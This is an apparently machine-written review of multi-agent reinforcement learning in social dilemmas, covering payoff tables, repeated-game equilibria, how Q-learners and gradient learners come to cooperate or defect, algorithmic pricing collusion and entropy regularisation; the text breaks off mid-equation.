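# Learning to cooperate in mixed-motive games: multi-agent reinforcement learning, exploration, and models of other agents

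## Mixed-motive games and learning agents

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several computer programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. At each step, an agent observes part of its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. It chooses actions according to a rule called its policy, and it learns by changing the policy to increase its total reward. On a team, all agents receive the same reward. In a zero-sum game such as chess, one side gains what the other loses. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) classes everything between these as mixed-motive, meaning that each agent has its own reward and the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. For example, each boat in a shared fishery does better by catching more, but all do worse if the stock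 collapses.

Agents that train together in a mixed-motive game may settle into mutual cooperation or mutual defection, or one may end up exploiting the other. Researchers have tried to influence the result by changing how agents explore, whom they train against and what they model about one another. Most of this work uses the same few games.

### The prisoner's dilemma and two related games

In the prisoner's dilemma two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, use these payoffs, with the row player's reward first in each cell:

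| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Row defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Defecting raises a player's own reward by 1 and lowers the other's by 2, whatever the other player does. If both players therefore defect, each gets −2, when each could have had −1 by both cooperating. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of a single round, meaning the only pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing its own choice alone.

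Game theorists label the four payoffs R (the reward for mutual cooperation), P (the punishment for mutual defection), T (the temptation, which goes to a lone defector) and S (the sucker's payoff, which goes to a lone cooperator). *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) defines a social dilemma as a game in which R exceeds both P and S, 2R exceeds T + S, and there is at least one motive to defect. The motive may be greed (T > R, exploiting a cooperator beats cooperating with it), fear (P > S, mutual defection beats being exploited) or both, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

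In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. The only motive to defect is fear, and there are equilibria where both hunt stag and where both hunt hare. In Chicken, two drivers head for each other. A driver who swerves loses face, but if neither swerves, they crash. Here greed is the only motive to defect, and in each of the two pure-strategy equilibria one driver swerves while the other goes straight.

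| Game | Both cooperate (R) | Lone cooperator (S) | Lone defector (T) | Both defect (P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | −1 | −3 | 0 | −2 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The Stag Hunt and Chicken figures are those of Leibo and colleagues.

### Repeated play

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD), the same two players meet repeatedly, so each can respond to what the other did before. A reward t rounds ahead has weight γ^t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains, the mathematics is the same if γ is the probability that the game continues for another round. The expected length is then 1/(1 − γ) rounds. The open end matters because if both players know which round is last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, so they have none in the round before, and so on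 back to the first.

A player could in principle react to the whole history, but much of the literature restricts players to memory-one policies, which depend only on the previous round. Five probabilities of cooperating define such a policy, one for the first move and one for each of the four possible joint actions in the previous round. In the table below, the player's own last move comes first, so CD means that the player cooperated and the other defected.

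| Strategy | First move | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always-defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the co-player's last move. Grim trigger cooperates until the co-player defects once, then defects forever. It needs to remember only the previous round because, once it has started defecting, its own last move shows that the co-player defected earlier. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its move after either of the two higher payoffs and changes it after either of the two lower ones.

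Memory-one policies are convenient because their value has an exact formula. When both players use them, the game becomes a Markov chain over four joint actions with known transition probabilities. Let u be the row vector of joint-action probabilities in the first round, M the four-by-four matrix of transition probabilities, and r the column vector of one player's payoffs. That player's expected discounted reward is u(r + γMr + γ²M²r + …), which equals u(I − γM)⁻¹r, where I is the identity matrix. An experimenter can therefore calculate how the reward changes when any of the two policies' ten probabilities changes, without simulating games.

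Whether tit-for-tat holds against deviation depends on γ. Take a player who faces it. A defection in any round brings that player 1 at once. In the next round tit-for-tat defects in return, which costs the player 2. The cost is 2 whatever the player does in that next round, because in this payoff table the effects of the two players' moves simply add up. Valued from the round of the defection, the trade is worth

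1 − 2γ.

When γ is above 1/2 this is negative, so every defection lowers the player's total, whether it defects once, every other round or forever. At exactly 1/2, defecting leaves the total unchanged. Two tit-for-tat players are therefore in Nash equilibrium whenever γ is at least 1/2, which corresponds to an expected game of two rounds. Foerster and colleagues set γ at 0.96, where a player who defects against tit-for-tat gains 1 and loses 1.92. Grim trigger has the same threshold with these payoffs. A defector gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round, for a total discounted loss of γ/(1 − γ), which is at least 1 when γ is at least 1/2.

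Always-defect is also an equilibrium, at every value of γ, because cooperating with a co-player that defects regardless lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and has no effect on later play.

Two tit-for-tat players are in a Nash equilibrium, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, write that the pair is not in equilibrium, because the best reply to tit-for-tat is always to cooperate. But against tit-for-tat, always cooperating earns exactly what tit-for-tat earns, so neither player gains by switching. Tit-for-tat does generally lack a stronger property, subgame perfection, which requires the strategies to remain best replies after every possible history. If one player defects by accident, the pair falls into alternating retaliation, and with γ above 1/2 the injured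 player would have done better not to retaliate.

### The folk theorem and equilibrium selection

Tit-for-tat and always-defect are two of infinitely many equilibria. According to the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any pattern of play in equilibrium, provided that each player gets more on average than it could secure against a hostile co-player, which is −2 in the IPD. Both players follow the pattern because any departure would set off permanent defection. For any fraction between 0 and 1, there is therefore an equilibrium in which the players cooperate with each other in that fraction of rounds.

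Some of these equilibria favor one player. Suppose that player B always cooperates, while player A repeatedly cooperates for two rounds and defects in the third. A averages −2/3 per round and B averages −5/3. If any departure from this pattern brings permanent defection, B then gets −2 per round. At γ = 0.96, neither player gains by deviating.

Learning agents can therefore reach a Nash equilibrium and still do badly. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a problem of equilibrium selection, since a group of learners has to reach a good equilibrium and an equilibrium can be arbitrarily bad. An equilibrium can last once the learners reach it, but which one they reach depends on where they start and how they learn.

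The Stag Hunt shows this in its simplest form. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a hare is worth 3 whatever the co-player does, a shared stag 4, and a failed stag hunt 0. If the co-player hunts stag with probability q, hunting stag yields 4q on average and hunting hare yields 3, so stag is better only when q is above 3/4. Two learners that both start above that threshold, and gradually adjust towards the action with the higher average return, will move towards stag. Two that both start below it, including learners that begin by choosing at random, will move towards hare. An outcome's basin of attraction is the set of starting policies from which learning leads to it, and here the better equilibrium has the smaller basin. In the IPD with memory-one policies, the basins lie in a ten-dimensional space, with five dimensions for each player.

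### Markov games, Coin Game and Cleanup

Few real dilemmas are a choice between just two moves. A Markov game is a more general model. It has a set of states, a set of actions and a reward function for each player, and a rule that gives the probabilities of the next state from the current state and everyone's actions. The state might be the positions of the players and of everything they can pick up, and each player often observes only part of the state. A game played once from a payoff table, such as the prisoner's dilemma, is the special case with one state.

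In a Markov game, an agent takes actions such as stepping left or turning round, and no single action amounts to cooperating. Leibo and colleagues argue that cooperation is a property of policies, and usually a matter of degree. Under their definition of a sequential social dilemma, the researcher picks a measure of behaviour and sets two thresholds on it. Policies beyond one threshold count as cooperative, policies beyond the other count as defecting, and those in between count as neither. In their Gathering game, where two players collect apples and can knock each other out with a beam, the measure was how often a player fired the beam. The researcher then plays the policies against one another and records the long-run rewards, which give the values of R, P, S and T. The game is a sequential social dilemma if these values satisfy the inequalities for a social dilemma.

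A two-by-two table cannot show the payoffs for more than two players. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) instead uses a Schelling diagram, which plots a cooperator's payoff and a defector's payoff as separate curves against the number of other players who cooperate.

Two of these games recur throughout the literature. Lerer and Peysakhovich introduced the Coin Game, in which a red player and a blue player move around a grid. The grid holds one coin, randomly red or blue, at a random position. When a player steps onto the coin, they collect it and a new one appears. The player gains 1 point for any coin, but if it is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. When both players take every coin they can reach, half the coins add 1 point to the joint score and the other half subtract 1, so each player expects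 0. When each takes only their own colour, every coin adds 1 point and each player averages half a point per coin. Taking a coin of the other player's colour changes the two scores by the same amounts as defecting in the payoff table above.

As Lerer and Peysakhovich point out, a player that sees only the current screen cannot sustain cooperation in this game, because the screen does not show who took which coin earlier. Agents need some memory to reciprocate, but even with memory, it is still an equilibrium for both to always defect.

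Cleanup is a group game, usually for five players, who earn 1 point for each apple they collect in an orchard. A river elsewhere on the map gradually fills with waste. The more waste it holds, the more slowly apples grow back, and above a certain level none grow. In the 2018 version by Hughes and colleagues, each episode starts just past that level, so nobody earns anything until somebody cleans. Players can also fine one another with a beam. Cleaning earns nothing, and a player cannot clean and collect apples at the same time because the river and the orchard are apart (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*). As long as others clean, a player earns most by staying in the orchard, but if everyone stays there, the apples run out.

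### Learning algorithms and the moving target

Most of the experiments use one of three families of learning algorithm. A Q-learning agent keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total discounted reward that follows from taking action a in state s. After each step, it moves the estimate a little towards the reward it has just received plus γ times the highest estimate for the next state. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes takes a random one to keep exploring. Instead of keeping such estimates, a policy-gradient agent adjusts the parameters of its policy directly, making actions more probable when they led to high reward and less probable when they led to low reward. An actor-critic agent combines the two ideas. Its critic estimates how much reward to expect from a state, and its actor changes the policy according to whether an action turned out better or worse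 than that estimate. Both versions of Cleanup described above used actor-critic learners.

Researchers developed these methods for a single agent in a world whose rules stay fixed. Q-learning, for example, provably finds the best policy under suitable conditions when the world is finite and does not change. When several agents learn at once, each agent's world changes because the others are part of it. An agent in the IPD may have learned to cooperate by playing against a co-player that reciprocated. If the co-player's learning has since shifted it towards always-defect, cooperating lowers the agent's reward by 1 per round. Meulemans and colleagues point out that co-players also learn from the agent's actions, so the agent itself helps to change their policies. A naive learner improves its own reward as if the others' policies were fixed. In the IPD, pairs of naive learners usually end in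 mutual defection.

### Measuring cooperation and exploitation

An outcome is cooperative when the joint reward, the sum over all players, is close to the highest the game allows. It is exploitative when one player earns more than mutual cooperation would give it while another earns less. To tell the two apart, researchers need the joint reward and also its division. A third common measure is the cooperation rate, the share of moves that are cooperative. Averages per round for five patterns of play in the IPD show how the measures differ:

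| Pattern | A's reward | B's reward | Joint reward | Difference | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 | 100% |
| Both always defect | −2 | −2 | −4 | 0 | 0% |
| A always defects, B always cooperates | 0 | −3 | −3 | 3 | 50% |
| A and B take turns to defect | −1.5 | −1.5 | −3 | 0 | 50% |
| A defects every third round, B never | −0.67 | −1.67 | −2.33 | 1 | 83% |

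With these payoffs, each defection lowers the joint reward by exactly 1, so the joint reward and the cooperation rate give the same information. Neither distinguishes steady exploitation from turn-taking. The last row is the lopsided equilibrium described earlier. Reporting only its cooperation rate of 83% would make it look like a success.

Larger games need a proxy for the cooperation rate. In the Coin Game, it is the share of a player's collected coins that match its own colour, where 50% means that the player ignores colour. In Cleanup, it is the amount of waste cleared. With more than two players, researchers often replace the difference in reward with an equality score, 1 minus the Gini coefficient (a standard measure of inequality). That score divides by the average reward, so it makes little sense for the IPD, where average rewards are negative. Du and colleagues found that there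 is little agreement across the field on how to measure cooperativeness, and that many measures fit only one task.

### Three meanings of modelling other agents

Papers on this subject use "modelling other agents", or "opponent modelling", to mean at least three different things. Suppose the red player in the Coin Game sees the blue player heading for a red coin.

*Predicting actions* means forecasting, for example, that blue will take the coin. It requires only a record of what blue has done in similar situations. Foerster and colleagues fit a policy to the co-player's observed moves by choosing the parameters that make those moves most probable.

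*Inferring goals or beliefs* means asking why blue is heading there. Blue may be indifferent to colour, or may be retaliating because red took a blue coin earlier. It may also wrongly believe that red will take blue coins whatever blue does, so holding back would gain it nothing. The forecast for this coin is the same in each case, but red's best response and the forecast for the next coin may differ.

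*Anticipating learning* means predicting how blue's policy will change in response to what happens now. If red responds by taking a blue coin, blue's next update may make it less likely to take red ones. An agent that predicts actions evaluates its reward at the co-player's current parameters, θ₂, while an agent that anticipates learning evaluates it at θ₂ + Δθ₂, where Δθ₂ is the co-player's next learning step. Since that step depends partly on the agent's own behaviour, the agent can try to steer it, which is known as opponent shaping.

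One agent may do more than one of these. Foerster and colleagues, for example, tested a version of their method that first estimates the co-player's policy from its moves and then uses the estimate to calculate the co-player's next learning step. But success at one is no evidence of success at another, since an agent can predict moves almost perfectly while assuming that the policy behind them never changes.

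### Capability and tendency

A low cooperation rate can mean that an agent is unable to cooperate or that it does better by not cooperating. In Cleanup, a player has to find the river, aim at the waste and judge when to return to the orchard. An agent that never learned these skills contributes nothing, however its rewards are set up. Another agent may clean expertly when it has to but free-ride whenever someone else is at the river. The two agents could clear similar amounts of waste.

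Du and colleagues list skills that an agent needs in order to cooperate with strangers, including working out who will reciprocate and adapting to unfamiliar conventions. An agent can also use these capabilities for other ends, such as exploiting those it expects not to retaliate. Some methods instead target the agent's tendency to cooperate, for example by adding a penalty to its reward when it earns more than the rest of its group.

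Lerer and Peysakhovich built an agent in which separate components determine how well it can cooperate and when it does. They trained a cooperative policy, which determines how well the agent can cooperate, on the sum of both players' rewards, and a selfish policy on the agent's own reward alone. During play, a separate rule estimates how much the co-player has gained by departing from the cooperative policy, and switches the agent to the selfish policy for a time when that gain passes a threshold. If an agent instead learns a single policy from its own reward, an experimenter has to infer both how well it can cooperate and when it does from the same behaviour, for instance by pairing it with a co-player that reciprocates and then with one that it can exploit without penalty.

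## Where agents that ignore each other's learning end up

### Why gradient learners defect

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the gradient that a naive learner follows always points towards defection. If the agent cooperates with probability p and the co-player with probability q, the payoffs used so far give the agent an expected reward of

−2 − p + 2q.

The slope with respect to p is −1 whatever q is. The agent would gain if q rose, but nothing it does in a single round changes q. Learners usually store p as 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where the parameter θ can take any value. The slope with respect to θ is −p(1 − p), which is also negative, so every gradient step lowers p, by smaller amounts as p approaches 0.

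Repeated play gives an agent a reason to cooperate if the co-player responds to what it does. Suppose the co-player looks only at the agent's last move, and let r be its probability of cooperating after the agent cooperates minus its probability of cooperating after the agent defects. A cooperative move costs the agent 1 at once, and it raises the chance of receiving a benefit of 2 in the next round by r. The move is therefore worth

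−1 + 2γr.

Against tit-for-tat, r is 1, so cooperating is worth more than defecting when γ is above 1/2, as before. Against a co-player that moves at random, r is 0 and cooperating is worth 1 less than defecting, as in the single round. At γ = 0.96, the two are worth the same when r = 0.52.

Early in training, co-players act almost at random. When two memory-one learners have all five cooperation probabilities at 1/2, the slope of each learner's total reward is −1 for its own first-move probability and −6 for each of its other four. The slope is −6 for those four because each applies in a quarter of the later rounds on average, and the discount weights of all the later rounds add up to 24. All five slopes favour defection.

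Further training does not lead to cooperation if both learners respond only to each other's last move. Their cooperation probabilities start at 1/2 and fall, so the difference between any two of them cannot exceed 1/2, which is less than the 0.52 needed to make cooperation worthwhile. Learners with random starting policies may start with a difference above 0.52, so for them defection is likely but not certain.

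Foerster and colleagues measured the outcome in 50 training runs, as a baseline for a method that anticipates the co-player's learning and cooperates far more often. Pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per step, close to the −2 that mutual defection gives, whether they used exact gradients or estimated them from sampled games. The reported rate of tit-for-tat was 20.8% with exact gradients and 20.0% with estimated ones. If a fifth of the runs had ended in cooperation, the average reward would have been about −1.8, so the rate cannot be the share of runs that did. An agent that always defects makes the same move as tit-for-tat whenever its co-player has just defected, so even defectors should sometimes match tit-for-tat.

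### Q-learners and out-of-date estimates

Two decades earlier, Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had paired Q-learners with tit-for-tat and with one another. All of them learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat, a fixed strategy that reciprocates fully from the first round. They had more trouble with another learner, whose policy kept shifting. The agents differed in how many past rounds they saw, whether they stored their estimates in a lookup table or a recurrent neural network, and how long they explored. Those with longer histories, lookup tables and longer exploration did best.

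A Q-learner updates only its estimate for the action it has just taken, so its estimate for an action it rarely tries can stay close to the starting value for a long time. This can produce cooperation even in a single-round game, as *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) showed for the donation game. Cooperating in this game lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the other player's by b. With b = 2 and c = 1, it is the prisoner's dilemma used so far with 2 added to every payoff, which leaves the incentives unchanged.

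Both learners in this analysis start with the same estimates and explore by choosing at random with probability ε. While they cooperate, their rare defections earn more, so the estimate for defecting slowly rises until it exceeds the estimate for cooperating. Both then defect, and their rewards collapse. Because they now update the estimate for defecting almost every round, it quickly drops below the estimate for cooperating, which has hardly changed, and both go back to cooperating.

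If ε is below 1 − √(c/b), which is about 0.29 here, this process can hold the two agents at a point where their two estimates are equal. At ε = 0.01, the formula of Geng and colleagues implies that the agents cooperate about 99% of the time. When exploration is rare, even learners that start out defecting reach this point if their starting estimate for cooperation exceeds the long-run value of mutual defection. With a lower estimate, or with ε at 0.5, they keep defecting. Geng and colleagues call the cooperative point a pseudo-equilibrium, because each agent would still earn more by defecting and the pattern persists only because they explore too little.

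### A proof that Q-learners can reach win-stay, lose-shift

Optimistic starting values can lead two Q-learners that remember only the previous round to a policy from which neither gains by deviating. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque et al., 2023) proves this for two copies of one learner that share a single table of estimates. The copies begin with a round of mutual defection and a policy of always defecting.

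A worked case shows which estimates have to be optimistic. Let mutual cooperation pay 4, mutual defection 0, lone defection 5 and lone cooperation −1, with γ = 0.6 and no exploration. Permanent cooperation is then worth 10 and permanent defection 0. The theorem requires the starting estimate for cooperating after mutual defection to lie between 0 and 3.75. The one for cooperating after mutual cooperation must lie between 3.75 and 10, and above the estimate for defecting after mutual defection. Learning then goes through three phases:

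1. Both copies defect every round, and the estimate for doing so falls towards 0. Once it drops below the estimate for cooperating after mutual defection, both cooperate there.
2. Play now alternates between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation falls towards 3.75, its value under this alternation. Once it drops below the estimate for cooperating, both cooperate there too.
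3. Both cooperate every round. The estimate for this rises towards 10, and the policy no longer changes.

The learners end up playing win-stay, lose-shift. Each phase takes a number of rounds proportional to 1/α, where α is the learning rate, the fraction by which each update moves an estimate towards its new target. A second theorem extends the result to learners that explore. If ε and α are small enough, these learners reach either win-stay, lose-shift or the alternating policy of the second phase with high probability.

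Bertrand and colleagues simulated each combination of α and ε 100 times for 2,000 rounds. They set γ to 0.6 and the payoff parameter that sets the incentive to cooperate to 1.8, on a scale from 1 to 2. Smaller values of both α and ε made cooperation more likely, and no run reached cooperation at ε = 0.2.

They also tried a neural network, whose starting estimates an experimenter cannot set directly, so they first trained it against a random co-player for 500 iterations. They then let it play itself while ε fell from 1/2 to 0.01. It learned to defect, then switched to win-stay, lose-shift after about 6,000 iterations. A random co-player cooperates half the time, so training against one gives estimates that are too high for mutual defection. Random early play can therefore help a Q-learner stop defecting later, even though it pushes a gradient learner into defection.

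The proof depends heavily on the shared table, which makes both copies switch to cooperation in the same round, so neither cooperates while the other defects. Two separate learners would usually switch at different times, and the first to switch would get a lower payoff. Bertrand and colleagues call the shared table the main limitation of their analysis, but they point to simulations in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (Barfuss and Meylahn, 2023), where separate learners still cooperated most of the time. Those agents kept moving between strategies but mostly played win-stay, lose-shift.

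### Which cooperative policies can last

Geng and colleagues also derived conditions under which learners that have reached a cooperative policy will stay with it. Suppose every agent follows a given policy. If the prescribed action earns strictly more than any alternative in every situation an agent can observe, the policy is stable, in the sense that learners close to it return to it. The criterion holds for ε-greedy Q-learning with rare exploration and for actor-critic learning. Applied to several kinds of game, it gives these conditions:

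| Setting | Cooperative policy | Stable when |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated donation game | Grim trigger | γ > c/b |
| Repeated donation game | Win-stay, lose-shift | γ > c/(b − c) |
| Changing partners with reputations | Cooperate only with partners in good standing | γq > c/b |
| Environment with a rich and a poor state | Cooperate only in the rich state | γ > c/b₁ |
| Environment with a rich and a poor state | Cooperate in both states | γ > c/(b₁ − b₂) |

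In the reputation setting, q is the probability that an agent sees its partner's reputation. Cooperating earns a good reputation and defecting earns a bad one. The condition assumes that agents always defect against partners with a bad reputation, so they only have to learn how to treat partners with a good one. In the last two rows, cooperation gives the other player a benefit of b₁ in the rich state and b₂ in the poor state. Any defection leads to the poor state, and mutual cooperation restores or keeps the rich one. Agents can then sustain cooperation without remembering past actions, because their actions determine the next state and therefore the benefit that cooperation brings there.

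A related condition applies to groups of k players who contribute to a common pool. The game multiplies contributions by r₁ in the rich state and r₂ in the poor one, and divides the proceeds equally. Cooperating in both states is stable when k < r₁ + γ(r₁ − r₂), provided γ(r₁ − r₂) is at least 1. In larger groups each player has less influence on the state, so cooperation is harder to sustain.

Tit-for-tat is missing from the table because it is never stable under this criterion. A learner that explores will occasionally reach each of the four situations and learn the best action in each. Against tit-for-tat, the same action is best in all four. If γ is above c/b, that action is to cooperate, even after the co-player has defected, so the learner drifts towards always cooperating. Below c/b it drifts towards always defecting. A pair of strategies can therefore be in Nash equilibrium, as two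 tit-for-tat players are, and still not last under learning.

With the payoffs of the naive-learner experiments (b = 2, c = 1), win-stay, lose-shift cannot be stable, because it would need γ above 1. A player who defects once against it gains 1, loses 1 in the next round when both defect, and then returns to mutual cooperation. The discounted net gain is 1 − γ, which is positive for any γ below 1. The discount condition in the proof by Bertrand and colleagues gives the same threshold, so their result cannot apply to these payoffs. Grim trigger is stable once γ exceeds 1/2, or about 0.51 when ε is 0.01.

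Grim trigger can become unstable when the benefit is larger. After mutual defection, an agent that cooperates loses c, but if its co-player happens to explore at the same moment, the pair returns to mutual cooperation. A patient agent can therefore do better by cooperating than by following grim trigger. With b = 5, c = 1 and ε = 0.01, grim trigger fails the exact stability condition when γ is above about 0.985, while win-stay, lose-shift remains stable.

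### How learners get out of defection

Always-defect is stable in the repeated donation game at every discount factor, so none of these conditions guarantees that learners will come to cooperate. Over 100 runs simulated by Geng and colleagues, however, agents did learn to cooperate, moving from always-defect to win-stay, lose-shift. The game had b = 5 and c = 1, and agents remembered one round. Their starting estimates favoured defection in every state, α was 0.1, γ was 0.999, and ε fell from 1 to 0.01.

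Geng and colleagues attribute this to sampling noise. Their agents update from batches of B observed interactions, and the random error in an update is proportional to 1/√B. With small batches, a run of unusual outcomes can push the estimates across the boundary between defection and cooperation.

They tested this in a single-round Stag Hunt with R = 4, S = 0, T = 2 and P = 1. The agents trained by self-play, starting from defection, with ε fixed at 0.1. They moved to cooperation faster with smaller batches and kept defecting with large ones. Under the paper's approximation for rare exploration, the rate of leaving defection in this game shrinks like e^(−B/16α), and the rate of leaving cooperation is far smaller, shrinking like e^(−4B/α). Noise favours cooperation here because R + S exceeds T + P, so cooperating is the better reply to a co-player that chooses either action with equal probability.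 In a Stag Hunt where that inequality is reversed, the same noise would favour defection.

The learning rate matters as well, though it appears in none of the stability conditions. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, present a map of cooperation between two Q-learners for different values of α and γ. The map has three regions:

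| Learning rate and discount factor | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Low α, high γ | High cooperation, sustained by win-stay, lose-shift |
| Low α, low γ | Some cooperation, at a low level |
| High α | Defection |

These descriptions are rough because the regions have curved edges. A learner with a high α overwrites most of what it had learned with the latest outcome, so an unpredictable move by the co-player can undo a coordinated pattern. The two agents earn nearly equal rewards across most of the map, but one earns visibly more around the edges of the high-cooperation region.

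The map is for a mild dilemma, with ε = 0.01. Cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 0.2 and raises the co-player's by 1.2. The gain is six times the loss, compared with twice in the naive-learner experiments. Under the conditions of Geng and colleagues, win-stay, lose-shift is stable in this game whenever γ exceeds 0.2. Equilibrium analysis for slow learners therefore allows cooperation over most of the range of γ, but the learning rate still determines whether agents cooperate or defect.

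More exploration can also help, depending on its form. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a moderate entropy bonus removes the defecting outcome in a prisoner's dilemma with environmental feedback (*Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*).

Actor-critic learners do not always defect either. In another experiment in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, they chose among 100 complete strategies for the repeated game with b = 5 and c = 1, and each strategy's reward was its long-run payoff against the current population. From a uniformly random start, the population moved first to always-defect, then to tit-for-tat, then to a generous version that cooperates after 24% of defections. It ended in a cycle among several strategies, with cooperation close to 100%. Some strategies in this population reciprocated from the outset, so a learner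 could gain by cooperating with them, whereas two agents that adjust single moves from a random start have no such partners.

### Pricing algorithms

The same question matters to competition authorities, who want to prevent cooperation between sellers. Firms do better if they all keep prices high than if they undercut one another, but each gains in the short run by undercutting. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let Q-learning algorithms set prices in a simulated market, with 1,000 sessions for each set of parameters. In the main version, two identical firms set prices at the same time and could base them on a limited number of past rounds.

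The algorithms settled on prices somewhat below the monopoly level and well above the competitive one. They were not told to collude and could not communicate. When one firm cut its price, the other punished it for a limited time, and both then gradually returned to the earlier prices. Collusion weakened as the number of firms grew but remained substantial with three or four.

Calvano and colleagues emphasize punishment because high prices can also come from a failure to learn. They cite a study by Waltman and Kaymak (2008) in which Q-learners restricted output and so raised prices. The effect was even larger when the learners had no memory and no concern for the future, although such agents cannot punish anyone. Cooperation in the pseudo-equilibrium of the single-round donation game is accidental in the same way. A firm could break such cooperation by exploring more, whereas undercutting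 a rival that punishes is unprofitable.

The algorithms were designed to explore widely and learn slowly. Their behaviour typically took hundreds of thousands of repetitions to stabilise, though prices began to rise much earlier. That is a long time in a real market, and other firms may change their software in the meantime. Bertrand and colleagues do cite field evidence from Assad and colleagues (2024), who found that pricing software at German petrol stations raised profit margins only when several competitors in a market had adopted it. This fits collusion between algorithms, but margins alone are not enough to determine what strategies the software had learned.

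### What a list of equilibria cannot predict

The defecting gradient learners and the cooperating Q-learners mostly played different games. In the repeated games where Geng and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues report cooperation, the benefit was five or six times the cost. Win-stay, lose-shift was stable in those games but could not have been stable in the game that Foerster and colleagues used. Part of the contrast may therefore come from the payoffs, so the results do not establish that Q-learners cooperate where gradient learners defect.

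The single-round donation game with b = 2 and c = 1 allows a fairer comparison because it has the same incentives as the original prisoner's dilemma. Its only equilibrium is mutual defection. Gradient learners reach it from any starting policy that leaves some room for change, while Q-learners with optimistic estimates and little exploration cooperate almost all the time. In the Stag Hunt experiment, the payoffs and the algorithm stayed the same, and the batch size alone determined how soon agents stopped defecting.

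Learners can also fail to cooperate even when cooperation is an equilibrium. In the game Foerster and colleagues studied, grim trigger is stable at γ = 0.96, yet their naive learners almost always ended up defecting. Where a pair of learners ends up depends on the learning rule, the starting policy or estimates, and the amount of noise and exploration, as well as the payoffs and discount factor.

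## The case for entropy regularisation

A gradient learner that has drifted into defection is unlikely to escape, because its updates shrink as its probability of cooperating approaches 0. Entropy regularisation counters this by adding a reward for randomness to the agent's objective. Engineers routinely use this term with a single agent to stop it settling too early on a poor policy. When several agents learn together, the term can also change which outcomes they reach, and in some dilemmas it removes mutual defection as an outcome.

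### The objective and its equilibrium

The entropy of a policy in a given state is

H = −Σ π(a) log π(a),

where π(a) is the probability of action a and the sum runs over all actions. With two actions, H is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one. It reaches its maximum, log 2 or about 0.69, if the agent chooses each half the time. An entropy-regularised agent maximises its expected value plus τH, where τ is the exploration strength. In a game with many steps, the objective includes the entropy at every step, discounted like the rewards.

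In a single-round game where the other agents' policies stay fixed, the best regularised policy plays each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/τ), where Q(a) is the action's expected reward and τ is the weight on entropy. An action worth τ more than another is therefore about 2.7 times as likely. When every agent plays this way against the others, they are in a quantal response equilibrium. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient in Games with Entropy Regularization*, define it as a set of policies in which no agent can increase its own reward plus the entropy term by changing its policy alone. This is the definition of a Nash equilibrium with the entropy term added. As τ approaches 0, the agents approach a Nash equilibrium, and as τ grows, they choose almost at random.

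In one round of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that cooperates with probability p against a co-player that cooperates with probability q has the regularised objective

−2 − p + 2q + τH(p).

Its slope with respect to p is −1 + τ log((1 − p)/p), which is zero when

p = 1/(1 + exp(1/τ)).

The co-player's probability q does not appear in this formula, so the game has exactly one quantal response equilibrium at each strength.

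| Exploration strength τ | Probability of cooperating | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | −1.88 |
| 1 | 0.27 | −1.73 |
| 2 | 0.38 | −1.62 |
| 10 | 0.48 | −1.52 |

The agents' payoffs increase with the strength of the entropy term, τ, but only because the agents defect less often. Cooperating still lowers an agent's own payoff by 1, and the probability of cooperating never exceeds one half at any τ. Removing the entropy term would make both agents go back to defecting. Entropy alone does not make cooperating more rewarding than defecting, so it can produce lasting cooperation only in games where cooperating is more rewarding under some conditions that the agents might reach.

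### How old preferences fade

In *Dynamics of Multi-Agent Actor-Critic Learning in Stochastic Games*, Geng, Barfuss and colleagues (2026) worked out how the entropy term changes the course of learning. They later revised the paper and retitled it *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*. They assume that actor-critic agents collect a large batch of experience before each update and that the critic learns much faster than the actor. Sampling noise then averages out, and each policy follows a differential equation.

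The equation says that the logarithm of π(a) changes at the rate

Q(a) − V + τ(−log π(a) − H),

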